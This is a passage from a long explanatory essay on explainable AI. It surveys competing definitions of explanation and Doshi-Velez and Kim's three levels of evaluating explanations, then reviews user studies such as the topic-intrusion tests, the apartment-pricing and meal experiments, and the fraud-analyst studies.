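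The invented pneumonia model from the background section shows how an explanation depends on the foil. An 80-year-old who breathes fast has a 31% chance of dying. If her doctor asks why her risk is higher than the 14% risk of a 60-year-old who also breathes fast, the answer is her age, which adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 point to her score. If the doctor asks why it is higher than the 12% risk she would have if she breathed normally, the answer is her breathing, which adds 1.2 points. Each answer is complete without mentioning the other factor. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper based on Miller's review, points out that such questions are often easier to answer than a request for every cause, since the explainer needs to understand only the difference between two cases.

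Miller also found that people select a few causes, in a biased way, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes. Statistics tend not to satisfy them without an explanation of what causes the pattern. These findings can help a designer predict which explanations people will accept, but people also accept bad explanations. The philosopher Andrés Páez makes a related criticism in *Axe the X in XAI*. He finds theories that tie explanation to its context useful for AI, but says they tend to describe how people use the concept of explanation without much concern for how they should use it.

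Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, disputes the claim that all explanations are contrastive. He adds that researchers should consider contrasts between models and between data sets, as well as between inputs. In the asthma case, for example, comparing two patients can show that the model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, but finding out why it learned to do so requires comparing the hospital records with what would have happened if patients had received ordinary care.

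### Who wants an explanation, and what for

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, collected the reasons researchers give for wanting explanations. From more than 100 publications they drew up a list of 29 aims, which they call *desiderata*. They assigned these to five groups:

| Group | Example | Two of its aims |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A doctor or loan officer who works with the system | Usability, well-founded trust |
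| Developers | A programmer who builds it | Checking that it works as intended, better performance |
| Affected parties | A patient or loan applicant | Fairness, ethical decisions |
| Deployers | A hospital manager who introduces it | Acceptance by users, compliance with the law |
| Regulators | A lawmaker who sets the rules | Trustworthiness, accountability |

Most of the publications claimed that explanations help with an aim without testing the claim, so the list is better evidence of what researchers hope explanations will do than of what they achieve. Where a paper didn't say who held an aim, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a group themselves, mostly by common sense.

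They also distinguish between a system being fair and a person being able to tell whether it is fair. They call these the *substantial* and *epistemic* satisfaction of an aim. Explanations mainly help with epistemic satisfaction. In the health-risk case, knowing that the algorithm predicted cost didn't make it fairer.

In Langer and colleagues' account, an explanation works by improving a person's understanding. A method provides information, the person uses it to form a mental picture of the system, and a better picture helps them achieve their aim. Researchers can check the picture by asking the person to predict what the system will do. They add that some aims may not be justified. A job applicant might want to know why they scored badly on a selection test, but the answer could help people cheat on the test and make it useless.

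In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) asks what an explanation should explain (the *topic*), to whom (the *stakeholder*), why (the *goal*) and how (the *instrument*). His rule is that people ought to use an instrument if and only if it helps achieve what the topic and stakeholder require of the explanation. The explanation can then serve a further goal, such as contesting a decision.

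For example, a loan applicant with no technical background who asks why a bank refused her should get a high-level account of how her details led to the refusal, not a detailed description of the system's internal processes. But another applicant interested in machine learning might want both, so knowing who is asking isn't enough to choose an explanation.

The rule doesn't identify which methods help with which goals, so researchers have to find that out by experiment. It also fits awkwardly with the argument from incompleteness. Buchholz holds that people can judge whether a method is suitable only if they first specify in enough detail what they want from it, which they can't always do. The pneumonia team, for example, didn't set out to investigate asthma, and they might never have seen the asthma rule if they had asked only for the reasons behind particular high-risk ratings. They could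 have set a broader aim, such as letting doctors look for anything odd in the whole model, but that would have ruled out few methods.

Kästner and Crook similarly argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that explainable AI has followed a divide-and-conquer strategy that doesn't show how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know to make it safe. They recommend *mechanistic interpretability*, which borrows discovery strategies from the life sciences to work out how a system is organised. Their view is compatible with defining explanations by purpose, since safety is a purpose. But it suggests that for some purposes, many small explanations for particular readers won't be enough, even together.

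### Explanation without an audience

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reject the idea that something counts as an explanation only if its audience understands it. They draw on the philosophy of science, which defines an explanation without reference to an audience, as a thing to be explained, some facts that explain it, and a process that connects the two, such as logical deduction.

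Their main example is a neural network that judges the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. When the network's developers tried it in a clinic, it agreed with expert radiologists 94% of the time on whether tissue was dense. To explain one of its classifications, someone could list every weight and connection in the network's 18 layers, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction.

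Erasmus and colleagues say this is still an explanation, even though hardly anyone could follow it. They argue that a valid deduction stays valid when it gets longer, and they make similar arguments about statistical and causal explanations. They conclude that making a system more complex doesn't make it less explainable. If there is a trade-off, it is between accuracy and how well people understand the system. Understanding depends on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist doesn't.

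They then define *interpretation* as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, |*x*|. Someone who only cares about positive numbers can replace |*x*| with *x*. The new explanation covers fewer cases, but it is simpler and exactly right for those it covers. For real networks the replacement is usually approximate. A researcher looks for a simple function *g* whose outputs stay close to those of the network *f*, for example by keeping this quantity small:

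∫ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² d*x*

The audience matters again at the second step, because whether *g* is easier to understand than *f* depends on who is reading. Erasmus and colleagues agree with Barredo Arrieta and colleagues that people need explanations suited to them, but they disagree about whether an explanation that nobody understands is still an explanation. This is partly a dispute about words, but the view of Erasmus and colleagues has a practical advantage because it requires an explanation to describe the world accurately, whatever its readers think of it.

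Páez replies that their claim is "either trivial or false", depending on whether it means only that something causes each output or that people can always give a true description of that cause. He argues that the deductive account requires general laws, whereas a network's weights are particular facts about one object. He also argues that nobody can verify the weights, because many sets of weights can produce equally accurate predictions.

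The point about laws is a fair objection to applying the deductive account in its original form, but someone could drop the word "law" and the classification would still follow from the weights. The point about verification is weaker. People can't work out a network's weights from its predictions, but a developer who has the file can read them. The objection is stronger for outsiders dealing with a secret system.

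Páez would rather talk about understanding than explanation, and he ties understanding to what a person can do with a system. Someone who understands a system can work out what it would do with different inputs, or can fix, improve or game it. For this purpose, he accepts simplified models that are only "true enough". Tying understanding to these abilities makes it testable, though researchers still have to decide how much error is acceptable for a given use.

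### Two test cases

Suppose the developers of the breast-tissue network produce a map that accurately shows which pixels of a mammogram led it to classify the tissue as dense. An engineer is satisfied because the map shows that the network relied on breast tissue and not on a label at the edge of the scan, but the patient sees only coloured spots and learns nothing about her risk of cancer.

An explanation can be persuasive but false. Buchholz describes a program that writes reasons for an image classifier's decisions, such as that a bird is a Western Grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. The program picks features that are visible in the picture and distinguish the species from others. Its designers wanted it to show how the picture is compatible with the classifier's answer, and left the classifier's internal workings to other methods. If the classifier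 had in fact recognised the bird by the water behind it, the program could still produce the same convincing sentence.

The definitions give different results for these two cases:

| Account | Pixel map, for the patient | Bird sentence, as an account of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Unclear, because the definition doesn't specify which human | Not clearly excluded |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Accurate but not relevant | Fails on descriptive accuracy |
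| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Fails for this audience | Not clearly excluded |
| Langer and colleagues | Fails, because she doesn't understand the system better | Fails, because it gives a false picture of the system |
| Buchholz | The wrong instrument for her | Depends on the goal |
| Erasmus and colleagues | An explanation that needs interpreting | Not an explanation |

The pixel map supports the view that an explanation must suit its audience. Even if the map is called an explanation, the patient still needs someone to translate it. Doctors tell patients about the main indicators in their test results but give colleagues the technical reasoning that leads to the diagnosis, as *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017) describes, and both versions can be accurate.

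The bird sentence shows why specifying an audience isn't enough. Developers who judge explanations by whether people like them may end up with a system that produces what Lipton calls "misleading but plausible" explanations. He compares this to hiring and college admissions, where people have attributed decisions to qualities such as leadership when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination. Buchholz's rule excludes the bird sentence if the aim is to know how the classifier works, but it doesn't clearly exclude it if the only aim is to make people trust the classifier.

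Murdoch and colleagues handle the two cases best because they judge accuracy and relevance separately. But purpose also affects what an explanation has to be accurate about. Someone learning to identify birds can use the sentence about the grebe whether or not the classifier used the beak, as long as the bird has the features described. An engineer who wants to know if the classifier will recognise a grebe on dry land needs to know what it relied on.

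## Three levels of testing an explanation

If the value of an explanation depends on who reads it and why, researchers have to test it for a particular use. Doshi-Velez and Kim described three kinds of test. *Application-grounded evaluation* tests an explanation with its intended users on the real task. *Human-grounded evaluation* also uses people, often lay people, but gives them a simplified task. *Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses no people and scores an explanation by a formal measure, such as how few features it mentions.

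| | Application-grounded | Human-grounded | Functionally-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The intended users, such as doctors | Often lay people hired online | Nobody |
| What they do | The real task, or part of it | A simplified task, such as predicting the model's answer | Nothing; a program computes a score |
| Measure | Results on the task, such as errors caught | Correct answers, speed or preference | A formal quantity, such as the depth of a tree |
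| Cost | High: experts' time and careful design | Lower: small payments to many people | Low: computing time |
| What a good result supports | The explanation helps these users with this task | People can follow this kind of explanation | The method does better on this measure |

*Interpretable Machine Learning: The fuss, the concrete and the questions*, a 2017 tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez, places the three levels on a single line. Tests further along it cost more and are more valid, meaning that their results reveal more about real usefulness.

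### Testing a decision tree with doctors

One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples is a decision tree of "depth less than 4" that helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions it can ask about one patient, so this tree asks at most three. An invented tree of that size might work like this:

- If the doctor hears no crackling in the lungs, the tree answers "no pneumonia".
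- If there is crackling and the patient has a fever, it answers "pneumonia".
- If there is crackling but no fever, it answers "pneumonia" when the pulse is above 100 and "no pneumonia" otherwise.

In an application-grounded test, some doctors would use the tree to diagnose young patients and others would work without it. The researchers would then use chest X-rays to count missed cases and false alarms. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a smaller version in which experts do a simpler or partial task. For example, doctors might work from written case notes, which takes less time and makes it easier to find volunteers.

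The result depends heavily on what the researchers compare the tree with. Doctors who see the tree get both an answer and the reasons for it, so a further group should see the answer alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim add another important baseline, which is how well people do the task with explanations produced by other people. They don't give a reason, but invented results show why it is useful:

| What the doctors see | Correct diagnoses |
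|---|---|
| No help | 80% |
| The tree's answer only | 86% |
| The tree's answer and the tree | 88% |
| The tree's answer, with reasons written by a senior doctor | 94% |

Most of the improvement comes from the answer, and showing the tree adds only two points. The senior doctor's reasons add eight, so there is room for a better explanation than the tree. Without that last row, a reader might conclude that explanations can't do much for this task. If the doctor's reasons had added nothing, the problem would probably be the task rather than the tree. The comparison with a human explanation is also realistic, because many users would otherwise ask a colleague.

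A good result at this level is strong but narrow evidence. It would show that this tree helps these doctors with these patients, but little about whether trees help loan officers. The tutorial lists this narrowness as a drawback, along with cost, because it makes studies hard to compare.

### Simplified tasks for lay people

Lay people can't diagnose pneumonia, so a human-grounded test gives them only part of the doctor's job, such as predicting the tree's output. Researchers may also remove the medical subject matter. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Kim and Doshi-Velez, asked people to recommend meals and drugs for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew.

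Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three tasks of this kind. In a *forced choice*, a participant sees two explanations and picks the one they think is better. For the pneumonia model, the choice might be between the path "crackling, no fever, pulse 110" and a list of weights. The researcher counts how often participants choose each kind. This is cheap and easy to run, but it measures preference, so participants may choose a false explanation because it reads well. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticise studies that ask which explanation is "better" without telling participants what they need it for.

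*Forward simulation* tests whether people can predict the model:

1. The researcher shows a participant the explanation and an input, such as a patient with crackling, no fever and a pulse of 110.
2. The participant predicts the model's output.
3. The researcher marks the prediction correct if it matches what the model really answers.

The right answer here is "pneumonia", even if the patient has bronchitis, because the participant has to give the output *f*(*x*) of the model *f* for the input *x*.

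In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees the explanation, the input and the output, and has to say what change to the input would change the output. For the same patient, "a pulse of 100 or less" and "no crackling" are both correct. "A fever" is wrong, because the tree would still output "pneumonia". Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a version that is easier to mark. They specify a change Δ and ask whether the model's score will fall, so the correct answer depends only on whether *f*(*x* + Δ) is smaller than *f*(*x*).

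Simulation tests have a loophole when the explanation comes from a separate method. An explanation that did nothing but encode the model's answer would let everyone predict that answer perfectly, and nobody would learn how the model works. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, close the loophole by showing explanations only while people are learning. They then remove the explanations and test people on new inputs. Their score for an explanation method is a ratio:

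utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

A score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

### The intrusion test

Doshi-Velez and Kim's concrete example of forward simulation comes from an earlier paper, *Reading Tea Leaves*, in which Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) studied whether people can make sense of *topic models*. These programs search a large collection of documents for groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and then describe each document as a mixture of topics. Nobody tells the programs what the topics should be, so there is no list of correct topics to check their results against.

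For each topic, Chang and colleagues took the model's five most probable words and added one that was improbable in that topic but common in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. Most people readily pick "apple" out of *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*. If the topic has no clear theme, as in *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, people have to guess. The topic's score, called *model precision*, is the share of people who find the added word.

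One topic from *New York Times* articles included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the model's own words. The model had found a statistical pattern that people didn't recognise as a topic.

A companion test examined how the model assigns topics to documents. People read a document's title and first few sentences and saw four topics, each shown as eight words. Three were the topics the model ranked highest for that document, and the fourth was an intruder chosen at random from the topics it ranked low. This test is closer to forward simulation than finding the odd word is, because people see an input and have to work out which output the model didn't give. Finding the odd word involves no input, so it mainly tests whether the model's categories match people's own.

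The tests were cheap. Chang and colleagues paid eight people 7 to 15 cents each to answer a set of ten questions, for a total of $0.56 to $1.20 per set. The tests also measured something that the standard scores missed, since models that predicted new text better often had topics that made less sense to people.

A good result on simulation would show that people can follow a tree the size of the pneumonia tree, but not that doctors make better diagnoses with it. A doctor might predict the tree's answer every time and still accept that answer when it is wrong.

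### When a formal measure counts

At the functional level, a program can score the pneumonia tree by counting its questions. Suppose an older training method needs a depth of six to classify 85% of past patients correctly, and a new one needs only three. The researcher can then claim to have found a better way of building shallow trees. A computer can also compare thousands of trees this way, which no panel of doctors could do.

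Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a formal measure most appropriate once someone has validated it with people, for instance in a human-grounded experiment. The claim that a shallower tree is more interpretable assumes that depth has been shown to affect understanding. But they accept unvalidated measures when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The score is then provisional, because the assumption remains untested.

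Validation for one purpose may not carry over to another. The 2017 tutorial included an exercise in which the audience followed a decision tree and then clapped, stomped or raised a hand, depending on the tree's answer. The trees grew from three questions to more than twenty. The slides for the largest one also included questions about its overall logic and its most important feature. Following one path through a big tree can be easy, because each input meets only a few of the questions, but that doesn't reveal how the whole tree behaves. Depth might therefore be a good proxy for interpretability for a doctor with one patient but a poor one for an auditor. The tutorial also raised the question of whether a model with five units will save more patients than one with ten.

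Researchers also have to specify which formula they validated. Nofshin and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 100 formulas for properties of explanations, including 23 for robustness. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks explanation methods on many such formulas, and one method comes second on one measure of faithfulness but sixteenth on another. Evidence that people benefit from "faithful" explanations therefore doesn't validate every measure of faithfulness.

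### Matching the claim to the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim mainly advise researchers to match their claims to the type of evaluation. They borrow this rule from the rest of machine learning, where a paper about reliability would draw criticism if it reported only accuracy. Researchers who claim that the pneumonia tree helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people on a closely related task. The formal measure is enough for a claim that a new algorithm finds shallower trees.

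A researcher who measures only a tree's depth breaks the rule by claiming that the tree will improve diagnosis, but the rule doesn't rank one level above another. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, found that this kind of gap between evidence and claim was still common three years later. Many studies of methods meant to give people useful explanations had not run controlled experiments with people.

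The phrase "closely related" is a weak point, since Doshi-Velez and Kim don't specify how close a simplified task has to be to the real one. Liao and colleagues, who include Doshi-Velez, regard this as an open question. They point out that someone who takes advice from a model often needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. Forward simulation can't test that, because people only predict the model's answer. Liao and colleagues suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether the model is uncertain. For the pneumonia tree, that would bring the simplified task closer to the doctor's real problem.

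### Predicting an untried combination

Testing every explanation on every task would take far too long, so Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to use results from some combinations to predict others. They proposed a table of tasks and methods partly for this purpose, and the pneumonia tree would fill one cell. The scores in the table would have to come from application-grounded tests, and they proposed collections of clinical cases and disputed loans, linked to experts paid to judge them.

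Suppose, with invented scores, that three cells out of four are full:

| Task | Shallow tree | List of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing pneumonia | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reviewing a loan | 0.4 | ? |

If a single factor explains all the scores, the list of weights does three quarters as well as the tree on every task, and the missing score is:

0.4 × (0.6 / 0.8) = 0.3

A loan company could therefore skip the list of weights without testing it. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare this to collaborative filtering, which predicts whether someone will like a film from their own ratings and other people's.

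The prediction depends on the assumption of a single factor. With two factors, the ratio between the columns can change from row to row, so the three known scores are consistent with any value for the missing one. Researchers then need a much larger table. For ten tasks, ten methods and *k* factors, the pattern has *k*(20 − *k*) independent numbers. Two factors therefore require at least 36 of the 100 scores, and probably many more, since real scores contain errors. A new task also needs a couple of scores of its own before researchers can calculate where it fits among the others.

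### Factors that might explain the scores

Researchers could avoid some of this work if they knew the factors in advance. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two lists of factors as hypotheses, one of the task factors already mentioned, such as time and expertise, and the other of features of the explanation.

| Factor | What it asks | The pneumonia tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | | |
| Global or local | Does the user need to understand the whole model or one decision? | One patient's diagnosis |
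| Incompleteness | What did the designers leave out, and how much? | Signs that the doctor sees but the tree ignores |
| Time | How long can the user spend? | Perhaps a minute |
| Expertise | What does the user already know? | What crackling suggests |
| **Method** | | |
| Form of chunks | Is the explanation made of features, named groups or examples? | Single features |
| Number of chunks | How many are there? | Three |
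| Structure | Does the explanation organise them into rules or levels? | Questions in a fixed order |
| Interaction | How do they combine? | Pulse matters only if there is crackling without fever |
| Uncertainty | Does the explanation involve probabilities, and can people understand them? | Only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" |

A *cognitive chunk* is a basic unit of an explanation. The term comes from research on memory. Lage and colleagues give the example of the string CIAFBINSA, which is hard to remember as nine letters but easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This grouping helps only people who know the three agencies, so the number of chunks in an explanation depends partly on the reader.

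A designer could shorten the pneumonia tree by defining "signs of infection" as a fever or a pulse above 100. The result would then be "pneumonia" if the patient has crackling and signs of infection, and "no pneumonia" otherwise. This gives the same answers with two questions instead of three. A doctor may already think in these terms, but a lay reader has to learn the new concept first and may take longer to use the shorter tree. In the experiments with aliens, new concepts, or chunks, slowed people down more than longer rules or repeated terms did.

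The two lists therefore overlap, because a user's expertise determines which chunks the user can handle. The 2017 tutorial moves the audience's training to the list of method factors. If the same explanation has a different number of chunks for a doctor than for a patient, a table of tasks and methods has to list diagnosis by a doctor and diagnosis explained to a patient as different tasks.

### Attempts to fill in the table

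Researchers have built parts of such a table, though not with the real tasks and expert users that Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind. The closest is probably the experiment by Colin and colleagues, who tested six explanation methods in three situations with 1,150 people hired online. All six methods produce heat maps that mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. In one situation, the classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background, and people had to discover this. In another, it identified families of plants from their leaves, which is hard for non-experts. In the last, it often confused two species of fox. The table shows the utility of three of the methods:

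| Situation | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Leaves | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Foxes | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

A single factor fits these scores badly. If it fit well, the husky row and Grad-CAM's score on leaves would imply a utility of 1.10 × (1.06 / 1.34) = 0.87 for Saliency on leaves, meaning that Saliency made people worse at predicting the classifier. Its actual score was 1.13, the joint highest in that row. The differences among methods on leaves are small and may be due to chance, and no method helped significantly with the foxes. Even so, Grad-CAM's large lead on the huskies disappeared on the leaves, so a company that chose a method from the husky results alone could easily have chosen badly.

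Other tables replace the scores with something easier to obtain. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* fills its cells with formal measures, so its table belongs to the functional level. Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts and 32 potential users of an investment program to rate twelve qualities of an explanation for different purposes. Experts rated completeness at 4.37 out of 5 for auditing a model but only 3.11 for helping with a decision. This supports the idea that needs vary with the task, but the ratings measure what people think they need, not how well they perform.

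Cost is one obstacle. Colin and colleagues spent about $50 to test one method in one situation, so testing 20 methods on 20 tasks would cost around $20,000, even with lay people and simplified tasks. Tests with doctors or lawyers would cost far more. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) calls exhaustive evaluation intractable because the people, data, methods and tasks all vary.

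Some researchers have therefore started from the factors instead of discovering them from a full table. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes finding out what a task requires before designing an explanation to meet those requirements. Nofshin and colleagues, again including Doshi-Velez, call testing every combination impractical and use simulated people to narrow the choice. Their simulated user is a small decision tree that learns from ten examples how to do a task with the help of an explanation. The researchers compared explanations by properties such as faithfulness and sparsity instead of by named method, ran the simulation across three tasks, and tested the most promising combinations on 156 real people. The simulation predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation, of which seven held for participants as a whole and 13 for the better-performing half.

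## Whether cheap tests predict real usefulness

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted cheap tests, hoping researchers would connect them to expensive ones. A good formula should predict which explanations people can follow, and people who can follow an explanation should make better decisions with it. Several experiments have checked these assumptions, with mixed results. But most papers on explanation methods include no test with people, and estimates of the share that do range from under 1% to about 20%.

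### How often researchers test with people

The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers with a phrase such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also mentioned testing with people in the title or abstract. They excluded 16 as off topic and assessed the other 237 by hand. Of those, 128 reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

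This figure is a lower bound. The search shortlisted only papers that used a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not one of these second words, so the search could miss a paper whose abstract described a "user study" with 500 participants. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the rate to only 7%.

Their other finding is more reliable. Of the 237 papers that used such phrases, 109 (46%) had no study with people. Some of these compared their explanations with human-labelled data, and others claimed that their method was explainable by design. Many of the studies in the other 128 papers were weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable.

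Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences claimed to do. The main contribution was a new method in 77% of the papers, and 56% tested faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability, and 11% included user studies.

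The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. A sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 70% to 96%, so the 11% figures are approximate. The share with user studies stayed between 9% and 11% at all six meetings they covered, which is reassuring, although a model that made the same mistake everywhere would also give steady results. At two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing, the shares were 19% and 20%.

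These results also suggest that the keyword search missed many papers. Eleven percent of 617 is more than 60 papers, from three conferences over about two years. Suh and colleagues found only about twice as many in a decade of literature.

The highest estimate is from Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major AI conferences over seven years. One in five tested the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked sensible.

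| Count | Papers included | Way of finding tests with people | Share with such tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainability terms in the title or abstract | Phrases in the title or abstract, then scoring by hand | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability at three conferences | A language model's answers about each paper | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | Over 300 that introduced a method at major conferences | A systematic review | About 20% |

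The last count is the best evidence of how often people who propose a method test it with users, because it leaves out theory papers and critiques that had no method to test. The 11% figure covers recent work at machine-learning conferences, and user studies are more common in human-computer interaction research. None of the three counts separates tests with the intended users on a real task from quick online questionnaires, so the share of papers with application-grounded tests must be lower than any of these figures.

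Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc explanations in a recent project. Fifteen said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Four had run a user study and twelve had used a formal measure. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The researchers conclude that practitioners ignore formal measures because nobody has shown that these matter for real work. That may be right, but they didn't ask people why they avoided such measures, and 24 of the 34 worked in universities.

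### What slows readers down

Many formal measures are counts, such as the number of lines in a list of rules. In their experiments with imaginary aliens, Lage and colleagues tested whether such counts predict how well people can use the rules. They wrote rule lists by hand and varied the number of lines, the length of each line, the number of new concepts and how often terms recurred. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would make a recommendation right or wrong.

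Each extra line added about one second to the time people took, and each extra concept added about six. Repeating terms had no clear effect. A measure that counts only lines would therefore leave out the kind of complexity that slowed readers most.

People took longer with rules that named a concept once and reused the name than with rules that spelled it out each time, by about 8 seconds in the meal experiment and 13 seconds in the drug experiment. The researchers had expected named concepts to be quicker to read, but the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. An algorithm that shortens its rules by inventing terms such as "signs of infection" could therefore score better on rule length but produce rules that are slower to use.

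None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so difficulty probably slowed them down instead of causing errors. This matters if the results are used to justify a formal measure, because a doctor with plenty of time cares more about errors than about speed. The participants were also unusually good at following rules. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept 367, mainly by excluding those who failed practice questions.

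### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Forward simulation is useful as a cheap test if people who can predict a model's output also use the model better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 lay people both predicted a model's output and used the model to estimate apartment prices. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

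The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group had no model, and everyone else saw identical predictions from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. For each apartment, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them too high.

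People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though the model's predictions were more accurate than their own. On the odd apartments, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake. A second experiment with cheaper apartments gave much the same results.

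The other two experiments suggest why. When people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note on the screen said an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked the strange layout.

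A developer who ran only the simulation test would have chosen the transparent two-feature model, with no warning that seeing its weights could keep people from noticing its mistakes. One line of text nearly removed this harm, though, so it isn't a fixed property of transparent models. It is also unclear how far the result extends to professionals, since the participants were lay people who earned a flat fee and each saw only two unusual apartments.

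### A proxy task compared with a real decision

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the same material for a simplified task and a real one. People saw 24 pictures of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 75% of the meals. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

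In the simplified task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI explained its decisions by showing similar meals or by listing ingredients, and 62% said they would rather work with the AI that showed similar meals. A different group of 102 people did the real task, judging the meals' fat content themselves. Among those who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients.

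On the real task, when the AI was wrong, people who saw similar meals still answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredients. They did better with the explanation that most of them liked and trusted less. Explanations helped overall, raising accuracy from 68% with the AI's answers alone to 74%. Without the AI, accuracy was 46%.

Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ in how much effort they require. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a meal by simply accepting the AI's answer. In a smaller study that fits this account, eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simplified task.

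The title's claim that proxy tasks mislead needs some qualification. Preferences reversed between the tasks, but performance did not. The simplified task showed no difference in performance, and the real task showed one only when the AI was wrong. The real task was also somewhat artificial, since the participants were online workers with no meal to choose. Only 19 of them saw the AI's answers without explanations. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

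### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Testing with professionals on their own task doesn't guarantee a reliable answer either. Two studies of an online retailer's fraud checks reached different conclusions with the same three analysts. The retailer's system scores each purchase for risk, automatically approves most low-scoring purchases and rejects most high-scoring ones, and leaves the cases in between to analysts.

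In both studies the analysts worked in stages, first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an explanation of the score. The explanations came from three feature attribution methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six features that had raised or lowered the score the most.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), fraud analysts were most accurate with the data alone, at 62%. Adding the model's score cut their accuracy to 51%, about the same as random guessing, because half the transactions in the sample were fraudulent. Adding explanations as well raised it to between 57% and 60%.

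Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, 2022) thought that this sample was part of the problem, because only 15% of the transactions analysts review are fraudulent. They repeated the experiment at that rate, with 500 transactions for each condition instead of 200 or 300. They let participants pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as analysts can at work. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

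Their other change was to measure money. Accuracy treats all errors alike, but missing a fraud costs this retailer more than blocking an honest customer. After looking at the data and talking to the analysts, the researchers set the cost of a missed fraud at 3 times the purchase price. They set the cost of a wrongly blocked purchase at 0.8 times the price, to allow for a possible lost sale and a small chance of losing the customer. An honest purchase that goes through is worth 4 times its price, because customers come back. The measure is then:

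share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value wrongly blocked + 3 × value of missed fraud) / (4 × value of all honest purchases)

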